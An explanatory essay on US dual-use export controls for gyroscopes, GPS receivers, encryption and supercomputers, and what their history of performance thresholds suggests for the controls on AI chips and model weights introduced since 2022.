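# What decades of export controls on navigation and encryption suggest for controls on AI chips and models

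## How dual-use export controls work

Export controls are laws that require a company to get its government's permission before it sends certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, are a harder case than weapons. For example, the gyroscope that holds an airliner on course can also steer a missile. Western governments have restricted trade in dual-use items since the late 1940s, and gyroscopes, satellite navigation receivers, encryption and fast computers have all spent decades under these controls. In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs dual-use export controls, began to put similar restrictions on the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). In January 2025 it issued a rule that also covered some AI models, but it later dropped the rule.

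### The technologies

Inertial navigation works out a vehicle's position from its own instruments, without outside signals. Accelerometers measure changes in speed, and a computer adds these up once to get velocity and again to get distance from the starting point. Gyroscopes measure rotation, so the computer can work out which way the accelerometers were pointing. Every gyroscope also reports a little rotation when it is still. This error, called bias, is measured in degrees per hour. On an aircraft, a bias of one degree per hour adds very roughly 60 nautical miles of position error for each hour of flight, because a degree of arc on the Earth's surface is 60 nautical miles. Nobody can jam an inertial system, so submarines, bombers and ballistic missiles rely on them. According to *Navigation Equipment*, a chapter of a handbook on missile-related exports, a missile's accuracy depends directly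 on the quality of its gyroscopes and accelerometers, though missiles that correct their course in flight by satellite signals or star sightings can use cheaper ones.

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of US military satellites that broadcast timing signals. A receiver that picks up signals from four satellites can calculate its position to within metres. Its error does not grow with time, so a cheap receiver can correct mediocre gyroscopes throughout a flight, and many guided bombs, drones and cruise missiles carry both. The signals are faint and an enemy can jam them, so armed forces also want encrypted signals and antennas that cancel out jamming.

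Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the work of trying every possible key, so going from 40 bits to 56 multiplies that work by 65,536. Encryption is useful for both military radio traffic and bank payments. Governments also have reason to restrict it because their intelligence agencies lose access to foreign communications that are well encrypted, a concern that hardly arises with gyroscopes.

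AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of simple multiplications in parallel, which is most of the work of training and running an AI model. US rules rate them by total processing performance (TPP), the peak trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 8,000. Armed forces want AI for tasks such as sifting intelligence, finding flaws in an opponent's software and guiding drones. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client briefing, the US controls are part of an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for the most advanced models, whether for military or civilian use.

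Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a finished AI model. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, so weights are of the same military interest as chips. Unlike a gyroscope, which has to be physically shipped across a border, weights cost almost nothing to copy and can be sent over a network. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so there is no sale at which an official could intervene. The US control list covered certain model weights until BIS removed the entry on 19 November 2026.

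### One gyroscope, from list to licence

Suppose a company in Ohio makes a fibre-optic gyroscope whose bias varies by only 0.1 degree per hour, and an aerial-mapping firm in Brazil orders ten of them.

The company first has to find out which department controls its product. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) lists several statutes that authorize export restrictions, among them the Arms Export Control Act and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The State Department runs the Munitions List, which covers arms, under the strict International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). At the Commerce Department, BIS runs the Commerce Control List, which covers dual-use items, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Products of the same type can fall on different lists. According to the regulations on eCFR, the government's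 online edition, a GPS receiver that decrypts the government's own signal is on the Munitions List. A receiver whose antenna adapts to suppress jamming is on the Commerce list, and an ordinary commercial receiver falls under a much lighter Commerce entry. Gyroscopes are also split between the two lists, so the Ohio company must check that its model is not on the Munitions List.

If it is not, the company looks for a match on the Commerce list, where each entry has a five-character classification number. Gyroscopes are in 7A002. The 7 stands for navigation and avionics, the A for equipment (rather than, say, software or technology), and the 0 shows that national security is the leading reason for control. The entry then sets a performance threshold beyond which an item needs a licence. For gyroscopes a lower number is better, so for most ordinary models the entry covers a bias stability of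 less than 0.5 degree per hour, measured over a month against a fixed calibration value. The month-long measurement matters because a maker can measure a steady bias once and subtract it, but a bias that changes over time causes navigation errors. At 0.1 degree per hour, the Ohio gyroscope is well inside the entry. If it had matched no entry, the rules would still have applied to it, but under a residual label, EAR99, that seldom requires a licence.

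Whether the exporter needs a licence then depends on the destination. Entry 7A002 is controlled for reasons of national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism. The missile technology reason applies only to gyroscopes good enough for, and usable in, missiles or drones with a range of 300 kilometres or more. Each reason has a column in a table of countries, and the exporter needs a licence if there is an X where that column meets the country's row. Brazil has an X for both national security and missile technology.

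An exporter may not need a license even where the chart shows an X, because some entries allow exceptions. BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* gives the example of a hypothetical $10,000 item shipped to Chad, which has an X under national security. That item's entry limits the exception for small shipments to $5,000, but a second exception, for shipments to a broad group of countries, may still apply. The gyroscope entry allows neither exception, so the Ohio company must apply for a license.

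Even when an item's classification and destination don't require a licence, the exporter must check the customer. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which exporters may not send specified items without a licence. Separate rules require a licence when the exporter knows the goods will be used for certain purposes, such as missile or nuclear programmes.

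Under BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the bureau has nine days from registering an application to approve it, give notice that it intends to refuse it, return it, or refer it to other departments. Referral is normal. In fiscal year 2000, Commerce referred 83 per cent of its applications, according to Congress's auditors at the GAO, and those took 54 days on average, against 28 for the rest. The Defense Department mainly reviews national security items, Energy nuclear items, State several kinds, and Justice encryption. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal, and a department that makes no recommendation in that time is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case moves up through two committees and a review board and, as a last resort, to the president.

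The process has a limit of 90 days, but the clock stops for some steps, such as the pre-licence check, in which US officials establish who the buyer is and whether the application is accurate. If the Brazilian government or the mapping firm prevents the check, BIS takes that into account too. Before refusing a licence, BIS sends the company a letter giving its reasons and, where possible, changes that would lead it to reconsider. The company has 20 days to reply.

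A licence covers only the goods, use and parties named in the application, and a false statement makes it void from the day of issue. If the mapping firm sells the gyroscopes to another company in Brazil or sends them on to a third country, the rules treat that as a new transaction that may need its own permission. BIS may check on goods after delivery, but it depends on the cooperation of the country where they are.

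### Know-how and foreign factories

Drawings, production methods and source code can leave a country without being shipped. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States has exported it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence (a "deemed export"). A conversation can count as a release, and so can letting the person inspect a machine, if the inspection reveals the technology. If the Ohio company assigns a Brazilian engineer who is on a temporary visa to its gyroscope line, it needs the same permission as it would to send the production drawings to São Paulo.

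Two exemptions keep the controls from covering ordinary science. The rules do not cover information that its owner has published without restriction, except for some encryption software. They also do not cover the results of fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or security reasons. A laboratory loses this second exemption for any result it decides to keep to itself. The same work can therefore be exempt at a university and subject to the rules at a company.

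The other extension covers goods that never enter the United States. US rules have long applied to a foreign-made product if controlled US components make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent for a few embargoed countries, with no minimum for some sensitive items. The foreign-direct product rules go further and can apply to a product that contains nothing American. They apply if the product is made directly from specified US technology or software, or in a factory where some essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is itself made directly from such technology.

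US export controls can cover goods made abroad, which matters a great deal for chips because factories outside the United States make most of the advanced ones. A chip made in Taiwan with no American components can still require a US licence if the plant uses American-designed production tools. The general national security version of the rule applies only to shipments to certain countries, while the version for advanced AI chips applies to shipments anywhere in the world. Morrison Foerster point out that BIS kept that worldwide scope when it rewrote its AI rules in November 2026. The rules can reach foreign factories because chipmakers find it hard to do without US equipment, and a factory that managed to would fall outside them.

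Both extensions concern the movement of things or knowledge, so neither fits remote access, where a customer uses chips in another country's data centre over a network and receives only the results. BIS covers this with a separate rule, in force since 19 November 2026, whose stated purpose is to keep buyers from using remote access to get round the existing limits (BIS, 2026).

### CoCom, Wassenaar and the missile regime

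One country's export control does little if the buyer can get an equivalent item from a country that does not control it. Officials call this foreign availability, and it is the main reason governments coordinate their controls.

The first permanent arrangement was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which the United States and its allies set up without a treaty in 1949 to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. Members agreed on common lists of controlled goods, and any one of them could veto another's request to sell a listed item. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, count 17 members, of which only the United States controlled re-exports, meaning what happened to goods after the first sale. After China entered the Korean War, it faced a stricter set of controls, ChinCom. CoCom lasted 45 years, and how well it worked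 is still disputed.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded it in 1996, is looser. Its members, including Russia, agree on lists of arms and dual-use items by consensus, but each government decides its own licences and no member can block another's sale. The lists bind exporters only once each country writes them into its own law. In September 2020, BIS (2020) revised 28 entries, including the one for gyroscopes, to implement changes agreed at the 2018 meeting. The last changes from the 2019 meeting reached the US list in March 2021, through BIS's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021). A delay of a year or more is tolerable for gyroscopes but probably less so for chips.

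The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a separate, narrower agreement from 1987. It focuses on missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres or more, and on their parts. *Navigation Equipment* gives the MTCR limit for gyroscopes as a drift stability of less than 0.5 degree per hour, the same figure as in the US missile-technology entry.

Under consensus rules, a single member can hold up a new control, so some governments have acted in smaller groups. The US list now has a range of classification numbers for controls that only some countries share, and Japan and the Netherlands added advanced chip-making machines to their national lists in 2023 and 2024.

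### What a control can aim at

People who argue over whether export controls work often have different results in mind. One possible aim is denial, meaning that the target never gets the item or anything equivalent. This is the most demanding standard and the easiest to check. Denial seems realistic only where there are few makers, all of them cooperate and the item is hard to copy.

An export control can aim to delay the target's access to an item. The measure of success is the number of years the control adds before the target gets the item. Nobody can observe when the target would have got it without the control, so every estimate of the delay rests on a guess. A five-year delay is worth a good deal only if the exporting country's own technology advances in the meantime.

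A control can also make a technology more expensive or difficult to obtain, which can matter even when the control has plainly failed to deny access. The buyer pays a smuggler's mark-up, settles for a worse product or has engineers reinvent something they could have ordered. But the exporting country's own firms also lose sales, some of them to the foreign competitors that the control was meant to hold back.

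The last aim is to reveal who is buying. A licence application gives officials the buyer's name, address and stated purpose, which they can test with a pre-licence check. A system that approves nearly every application blocks few sales but may still be a good source of intelligence. This aim conflicts with the aim of denial, because a buyer who expects a refusal has reason to go through an intermediary instead of applying.

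Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, argue that the United States has not settled whether its controls on AI chips should cap Chinese capability, slow its growth or only shape the conditions under which it develops. Their example is the January 2026 decision to consider sales to China of the H200, a powerful chip from the US company Nvidia, case by case. The decision drops the aim of denying China the chip, but the licences require applicants to disclose who will use it remotely.

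## Performance limits on gyroscopes, GPS receivers and computers

Control lists mostly use performance thresholds to specify which gyroscopes or computers are controlled, such as the 0.5 degree per hour threshold that covered the Ohio company's gyroscope. When BIS copies a new Wassenaar threshold into the Commerce list, it usually explains in a sentence or two why the figure changed.

BIS's explanations for its rule changes suggest that officials loosen limits when buyers can get the item anyway, and tighten them where they can find a level of performance that armed forces need and few civilians do. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2008 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2009) raised the limit for one class of integrated circuits from 1,000 terminals (a chip's outside connections) to 1,500, because chips with more than 1,000 were "losing controllability" and civilian products needed them. It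 also released encrypted wireless devices with a range of up to 30 metres, such as headsets, because factories around the world made them and most buyers were civilians. But it tightened the limits on signal generators, which engineers use to test radio equipment, at the frequencies that most concern the armed forces, while leaving most commercial models free.

### Gyroscopes and accelerometers

The limits on inertial instruments are based on how instrument errors become navigation errors. Suppose a gyroscope reports a constant false rotation of 0.01 degree per hour. After an hour, the navigation computer's estimate of its orientation is wrong by 0.01 degree, or 0.000175 radian. Multiplying that angle by the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres, gives a position error of about 1.1 kilometres. The error grows by about the same amount every hour, and it grows ten times faster with a gyroscope that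 has ten times the false rotation.

An accelerometer with a bias *b* adds an error of *b* to each reading. Over a time *t*, the computer turns this into a velocity error of *bt* and a position error of ½*bt*². Makers state the bias in micro-g, millionths of the acceleration due to gravity. At 130 micro-g, a limit on the Commerce list, the position error is about 2 metres after one minute, 57 metres after five and 230 metres after ten. The formula fails on longer flights because the computer has to subtract gravity from the accelerometer readings. Once its estimate of position is wrong, it subtracts gravity in slightly the wrong direction, which pushes the estimate back towards the truth. The error then swings back and forth about every 84 minutes, in this case by up to 1.7 kilometres, and does not keep growing.

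Accelerometers therefore matter most on short flights and gyroscopes on long ones. In the first five minutes, the 0.01-degree gyroscope adds about 2 metres of error and the accelerometer adds 57. After ten hours, the gyroscope has added about 11 kilometres, while the accelerometer's error is still under 1.7 kilometres.

The list covers gyroscopes that drift by as much as 0.5 degree per hour, which are still useful in ballistic missiles. A cruise missile that flew for an hour on one, without outside correction, would end up about 55 kilometres off course. But a ballistic missile steers mainly while its engine burns, which lasts about a minute for a missile with a range of 300 kilometres. In that minute the gyroscope drifts by less than a hundredth of a degree, which shifts the point of impact by a few tens of metres. A gyroscope ten times worse would shift it by a few hundred metres, which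 might not matter much to a country with a nuclear warhead. The limit therefore hinders accurate missiles more than crude ones.

The table compares the 2001, 2008 and 2012 editions of *Category 7*, the navigation chapter of the Commerce list in the Export Administration Regulations. An item needs to meet only one condition in a cell, unless otherwise noted. "Scale factor" is the ratio between an instrument's reading and the true motion.

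| Entry | 2001 | 2008 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerometers (7A001) | Only if designed for inertial navigation or guidance: bias stable to under 130 micro-g over a year; scale factor stable to under 130 parts per million over a year; works above 100 g | Up to 15 g: same two stability figures, whatever the purpose. Above 15 g: bias repeatable to under 5,000 micro-g and scale factor to under 2,500 parts per million. Above 100 g: any model for inertial navigation or guidance | As in 2008, but free if it measures only vibration or shock |
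| Gyroscopes (7A002) | Drift stable to under 0.1 degree per hour over three months (models for below 10 g) or under 0.5 (10 to 100 g); works above 100 g | Bias stable to under 0.5 degree per hour over one month (up to 100 g); angle random walk of 0.0035 degree per root hour or less; separate limits for fast-turning models; works above 100 g | Same figures, with the 0.5 and 0.0035 limits only for models that measure under 500 degrees per second |
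| Inertial systems (7A003) | Position error of 0.8 nautical mile per hour or less; works above 10 g | Same, now including ships; systems that also use satellite navigation, if accurate to under 10 metres for up to four minutes after losing the signal; some north-finding equipment | As in 2008 |

Nearly every change between 2001 and 2008 widened the controls. For gyroscopes made for gentle motion, the drift limit rose from 0.1 degree per hour to 0.5, so models that drifted up to five times as much needed a licence. BIS also cut the test period from three months to one. Gyroscopes have less time to drift in one month, so more models fell within the limit. The higher limit partly brought the general rule into line with a separate entry, which already required licences in 2001 for gyroscopes under 0.5 degree per hour if they were usable in missiles.

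The lists don't give reasons for the new limits, but the limits fit a change in how makers built gyroscopes. Older gyroscopes contain a spinning mass. Ring-laser and fibre-optic gyroscopes instead send two beams of light in opposite directions round a closed path and measure the shift between them when the path rotates. *Navigation Equipment* described the fibre-optic type as likely to become the cheapest gyroscope yet. Optical gyroscopes have noise called angle random walk, a random error in angle that grows with the square root of time. At 0.0035 degree per root hour, the typical error is 0.0035 degree after one hour and 0.007 after four. Calibration can't remove this error, because it differs from one run to the next. The 2008 list limits angle random walk but exempts spinning-mass gyroscopes.

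The 2008 list also covers gyroscopes that can follow rotations of 500 degrees per second or more, if their bias is stable to under 40 degrees per hour when measured over three minutes. At 40 degrees per hour, the error over those three minutes adds up to 2 degrees. A gyroscope with that much error is useless in an aircraft, but could be good enough for a small missile or a guided shell, which turns fast and flies for a minute or two.

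For accelerometers, officials changed the properties they measured as well as the thresholds. The missile entry of 2001 covered accelerometers that could detect an acceleration of 0.05 g or less, which a cheap chip can do, or whose readings departed from a straight line by no more than 0.25 per cent of full scale. The 2008 version covers those whose bias repeats to within 1,250 micro-g and whose scale factor repeats to within 1,250 parts per million, both over a year. These measures are much closer to what a guidance engineer needs to know. Officials also dropped the general entry's condition that the accelerometer be designed for navigation, so a maker could no longer avoid the entry by describing its product as something else.

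The limit for systems that also use satellite signals is 10 metres of error after four minutes without the signal. By the formula ½*bt*², a leftover accelerometer bias of about 35 micro-g would produce that error. This bias is nearly four times smaller than the 130 micro-g limit for the accelerometer alone. But the system can use the satellite signal to measure and subtract its accelerometers' bias until the moment of jamming, so a fairly ordinary accelerometer may be good enough. It has to be steady for a few minutes, which a year-long test does little to measure.

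Performance alone could not distinguish navigation systems for bombers from those for airliners. Good airliner systems achieve an error of 0.8 nautical mile per hour, which corresponds to a gyroscope bias of about 0.013 degree per hour. The list therefore exempts any system that the aviation authority of a member country has certified for civil aircraft.

The main limits hardly changed. The 130 micro-g and 0.8 nautical mile limits are the same in all three editions, and the 0.5-degree limit for gyroscopes is still in force. In 2009, BIS corrected only wording and punctuation in the entry for inertial systems.

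### GPS receivers

A hiker's GPS receiver can be as accurate as a missile's, so officials looked for conditions other than accuracy that only weapons meet. Under the 2001 rules, a receiver was on the State Department's Munitions List if it could give results above 60,000 feet (about 18 kilometres) and at 1,000 knots (515 metres per second) or more. A receiver was also listed if it could decrypt the military signal, had an antenna that blanks out jammers, or was designed for the large drones that the MTCR focuses on.

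By 2008 the missile-technology entry had replaced its combined height and speed limit with a single speed limit, 600 metres per second, for receivers designed for use in the air. The entry no longer covered a receiver that worked at 550 metres per second and 20 kilometres up, but it now covered one that worked at 700 metres per second, even if only at low altitude.

The speed limit of 600 metres per second has a sound basis in physics. Ignoring air resistance, an object launched at that speed can travel at most about 37 kilometres. A ballistic missile needs about 1,700 metres per second to reach 300 kilometres, so a receiver that stops working at 600 cannot guide it through the last part of its engine burn. Airliners fly at about 250 metres per second, so the limit does not affect civil aviation. But most cruise missiles fly at about the same speed as airliners, so it does not affect them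 either. The list covers receivers for cruise missiles only if the maker designed or modified them for missiles, which depends on the maker's intentions and is harder to prove.

The limit is also weaker than a limit on a gyroscope, because it is usually set in the receiver's software. The chip can track satellites at higher speeds, but the software stops it from reporting its position. Anyone who can write receiver software can leave the limit out. Some makers have also applied the old height and speed figures more strictly than the rule required, cutting off the receiver when it passes either one instead of both, which has annoyed scientists who fly research balloons.

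The rules on jam-resistant antennas have become more exact. In 2012 BIS's list described "adaptive antenna systems", which process signals to create blind spots in the direction of a jammer, and it exempted receivers that only filter, switch or combine signals from several ordinary antennas. The State Department licensed adaptive antennas at that time, but they have since moved to the Commerce list.

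### Computers

Until the mid-1980s, companies needed US government approval to sell nearly any computer to a communist country. Personal computers made this policy impractical, because manufacturers around the world were making millions of them and selling them through many shops. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on the first group, including the IBM PC-XT, and officials concentrated on the fastest machines. This history comes from *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study that the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned.

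Only the United States and Japan made many supercomputers. From 1984 the two governments kept a joint list of the ten or so fastest models, and added a new one if it exceeded 100 million floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with decimal places) per second. Neither published the rules, and manufacturers came to think that licensing decisions were arbitrary. In December 1988 the US Commerce Department proposed a public definition of a supercomputer, set at 160 million operations per second, the peak speed of the 1976 Cray-1. After three years of argument, the two governments settled in 1991 on 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

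Within two years, ordinary office workstations counted as supercomputers under the export rules. When Bill Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the limit. His administration proposed 2,000 MTOPS that September, and the figure became 1,500 after talks with Japan.

Goodman and colleagues wanted to replace this bargaining with a test that anyone could repeat. They argued that controls on fast computers make sense only if some important military problems need such computers, some hostile countries could use them for those problems, and governments can control who gets them. From these premises they drew a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computers that governments cannot keep from a determined buyer. They estimated it from factors such as a computer's size, how many were sold, how many sellers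 there were and how easily an owner could add processors, and they assumed that any model becomes uncontrollable after about two years on the market. The upper bound is the speed at which the first important military uses begin, since a higher limit would let through computers fast enough for those uses. A useful limit has to lie between the two, so no limit can work if the lower bound rises above the upper one.

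*Building on the Basics*, a 1995 study of US export controls on high-performance computers, put the lowest enforceable limit in mid-1995 at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). It identified a group of military research tasks starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of operational tasks, such as detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, starting at about 10,000. The government could therefore set an enforceable limit below the level these tasks required. But the study projected that the lowest enforceable limit would rise to about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, passing the start of the research group, and to more than 16,000 before 2000, passing the start of both groups. On these projections, the policy would remain useful for less than five years unless someone identified important uses at higher speeds. The study recommended reviewing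 the limit at least once a year.

The 1998 sequel, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker. They found many military uses, but struggled to find one that was extremely important, that a hostile country would probably pursue, and that would suffer badly without a computer that governments could still control.

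In January 1996 the Clinton administration raised the limits, using the Stanford study as its main evidence, and divided countries into four groups. Western Europe and Japan needed no licence. For China, Russia and others in the third group, the limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military buyers or those connected with weapons programmes. Commerce issued 395 computer export licences in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997.

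| Date | Limit for sales to countries such as China and Russia |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS (civilian buyers), 2,000 (military buyers) |
| 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops |
| 2017 | 16 weighted teraflops, up from 12.5 |

Congress's auditors thought the evidence for the 1996 change was thin. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the Stanford team had not shown that computers at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were beyond control. The team had not worked out what control would cost, and its criteria were vague. For example, it put the number of machines at which tracking becomes difficult at anywhere from 200 to several thousand. Officials could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers when the study had called everything below 4,000 uncontrollable. No one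 in the government had assessed what the buyers would do with the machines, though the Stanford team had said that this was missing.

GAO also looked at foreign supply and reached a different answer from the Stanford team's. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market and had to follow American rules. Two of the three Japanese competitors told GAO that they sold nothing to the third group of countries, and only one European maker sold to them. GAO concluded that those countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions. GAO and the Stanford team disagreed partly because they defined "available" differently. GAO asked whether a foreign company would openly sell an equivalent machine, while the Stanford team asked whether an American machine would leak out through resellers and second-hand sales. Both could be right, but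 neither had good data on leakage, which mattered most.

The best evidence on military use came two and a half years after the decision. According to GAO, the Energy Department, which runs the US nuclear laboratories, concluded in June 1998 that fast computers would help China's nuclear programme most, especially if a test ban came into force. Russia had less to gain because it had already tested so much. India and Pakistan could make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS than before, because their tests that May had given them data for the calculations. A country starting a nuclear programme could design a simple bomb with personal computers. The upper bound therefore depends on the buyer and can fall suddenly when the buyer gets new data, so a single number for a whole group of countries can only be a compromise. GAO reported in September 1998 that, for uses other than nuclear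 weapons, the government had not identified which speeds mattered to which countries.

The larger problem was that a buyer could combine weaker machines. A company could export a computer below the limit, and the owner could later add processors without the maker's knowledge. GAO asked government agencies for cases of this and they had none, though such upgrades would be hard to notice. Clustering, or linking ordinary computers over a network to share a task, was even harder to stop because none of the parts needed a licence. Fifty machines of 2,000 MTOPS have a theoretical total of 100,000. They come close to it on problems that split into nearly independent pieces, but fall well short on problems whose pieces must constantly exchange results. MTOPS did not capture this difference because it measured only the processors, not the connections between them. Goodman and colleagues had warned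 in 1995 that their study barely covered networked machines. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) judged the whole system ineffective because of clustering, called MTOPS an outdated and invalid measure, and asked for a panel of experts to consider alternatives.

The government's main response was to keep raising the limit. In January 2001 it went to 85,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found the decision poorly justified, since the president's report acknowledged clustering but did not cover every significant military use at the new speeds. A year later the limit rose to 190,000. According to IT World Canada, the Bush administration expected the market to fill up with machines that used 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, and argued that other countries would sell them if the United States did not. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) asked for a more thorough analysis. A June 2006 GAO report,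 listed by LegiStorm, again found that the president's justification did not fully meet the requirements of a November 1997 law. For eight years, the auditors objected that the White House showed the computers would be easy to get but left out what hostile countries could do with them, which in terms of the Stanford test meant estimating the lower bound and ignoring the upper one.

In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance. This measure counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more, and multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for other processors. The unit is the weighted teraflop, a trillion of these adjusted operations per second. The new measure was a better guide to scientific computing performance, but it did not address clusters of machines that are each below the limit.

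The new limit also had to keep rising. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2016 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2017) raised it from 12.5 to 16 weighted teraflops to keep up with improvements in processors. BIS expected no change in the number of licence applications, so the increase only maintained the existing level of control. The limit on software and know-how for designing computers rose from 0.04 weighted teraflops before December 2009 to 8 in 2017, a 200-fold increase in under eight years. The process is slow for such a fast-moving market. Congress requires the president to report 60 days before raising the computer limit, so the 2017 computer limit took effect about six weeks after the rest of the rule.

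### What makes a limit last

The limits on gyroscopes and computers were both originally meant to separate civilian from military performance. The limit for civilian computer sales to China rose 27-fold between 1996 and 2002, while the gyroscope limit has not loosened since 2001. This is partly because the Earth's radius is fixed, so a missile needs the same gyroscope performance for a given accuracy as it did 30 years ago. Civilian demand for better gyroscopes is also modest, since most phones and cars can rely on satellite signals. Civilian computer buyers, however, want more speed every year and pay for the research that delivers it, so machines that only weapons laboratories could afford are soon used in offices.

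Combining gyroscopes also brings a smaller gain than combining computers. Averaging the readings of 100 equally accurate gyroscopes with independent errors cuts the error only tenfold, because random errors shrink with the square root of the number of instruments, whereas linking 100 computers can give nearly 100 times the speed on a problem that divides well. A limit on a single device therefore restricts a buyer of gyroscopes far more than a buyer of computers.

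A limit can also last without being effective. *Navigation Equipment* lists companies in 14 countries, including China, Russia and North Korea, that make gyroscopes good enough to fall under the missile regime. By the Stanford test, the limit does little to restrain a country that makes its own gyroscopes. The GPS speed limit has lasted largely because it barely affects civilian users, even though any competent programmer can remove it.

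Regular revision can make up for some of this, and people have long suggested making it automatic. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed supercomputer limits obsolete and proposed indexing them so that they would rise as ordinary machines improved. Indexing would have spared officials repeated fights over the figure, but it would not have shown whether the limit still stopped anything that mattered.

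AI chips are much more like computers than gyroscopes in these respects. Commercial demand drives their improvement, and AI companies already run them in clusters of many thousands. If the earlier pattern holds, officials will have to keep revising any limit on the speed of a single chip, and the limit will do little to stop a buyer who can get enough slower chips and link them well. Limiting the speed of the links between chips, which MTOPS left out, therefore makes as much sense as limiting the speed of the chips.

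## Performance limits on AI chips since 2022

BIS's first limit on AI chips, in October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China if both its calculating speed and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips were above set thresholds. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, kept selling to China by slowing the links between chips without reducing their calculating speed. BIS has since revised the limits or the terms of sale almost every year, twice in response to Nvidia chips designed to fall just under the existing limits.

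### Measuring an AI chip

The 2006 measure of computer performance excludes operations on numbers shorter than 64 bits, but AI models work well with much shorter numbers, and a chip can process far more of those each second. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, does about 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers but fewer than 10 trillion on 64-bit ones. Under the 2006 measure it scores less than 9 weighted teraflops, below the 2017 limit of 16 for computers.

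Total processing performance (TPP) counts operations on short numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula as TPP = 2 × MAC × *b*, where MAC is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions, and *b* is the bit length. The formula includes a 2 because each step is two operations, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest score among them. TPP excludes speed gained by skipping zeros.

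The A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. At 8 bits the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so the score is the same. The H100, its successor, does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and scores about 15,800.

Performance density, which BIS added in 2023, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Only silicon with modern transistors counts towards the area, so a maker can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon with older transistors. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 6.0. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of 19.4.

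| Chip | TPP | Density | Speed of links to other chips (GB per second) | Speed of memory (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

### October 2022: processing power and links

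BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added entry 3A090 to the Commerce list. It covered chips that reached 4,800 TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. According to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the entry took effect on 21 October, applied only to China and came with a presumption that BIS would refuse a licence. The A100 scores 4,992 TPP and exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second, so officials appear to have based both limits on that chip.

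Companies train large models on thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results. A limit on the links between chips was therefore a reasonable way to hold back this training while leaving smaller users alone. BIS (2022) said in a public briefing that month that it had kept the measures narrow to limit their effect on trade.

But a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both figures, so a maker could avoid the requirement by lowering either one. Within about a month, Nvidia was selling the A800, an A100 with its links cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in 2023, with the full processing power of the H100 but less than half its link speed.

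A rough calculation shows why slower links reduce training speed so little. Suppose a training step on an H100 takes 100 units of time, 10 of which the chip spends waiting for data from other chips. The H800's links are 2.25 times slower, so the wait rises to 22.5 units and the whole step to 112.5. The buyer can make up the loss with about an eighth more chips. Good programmers can reduce the loss by letting the chip calculate while it waits.

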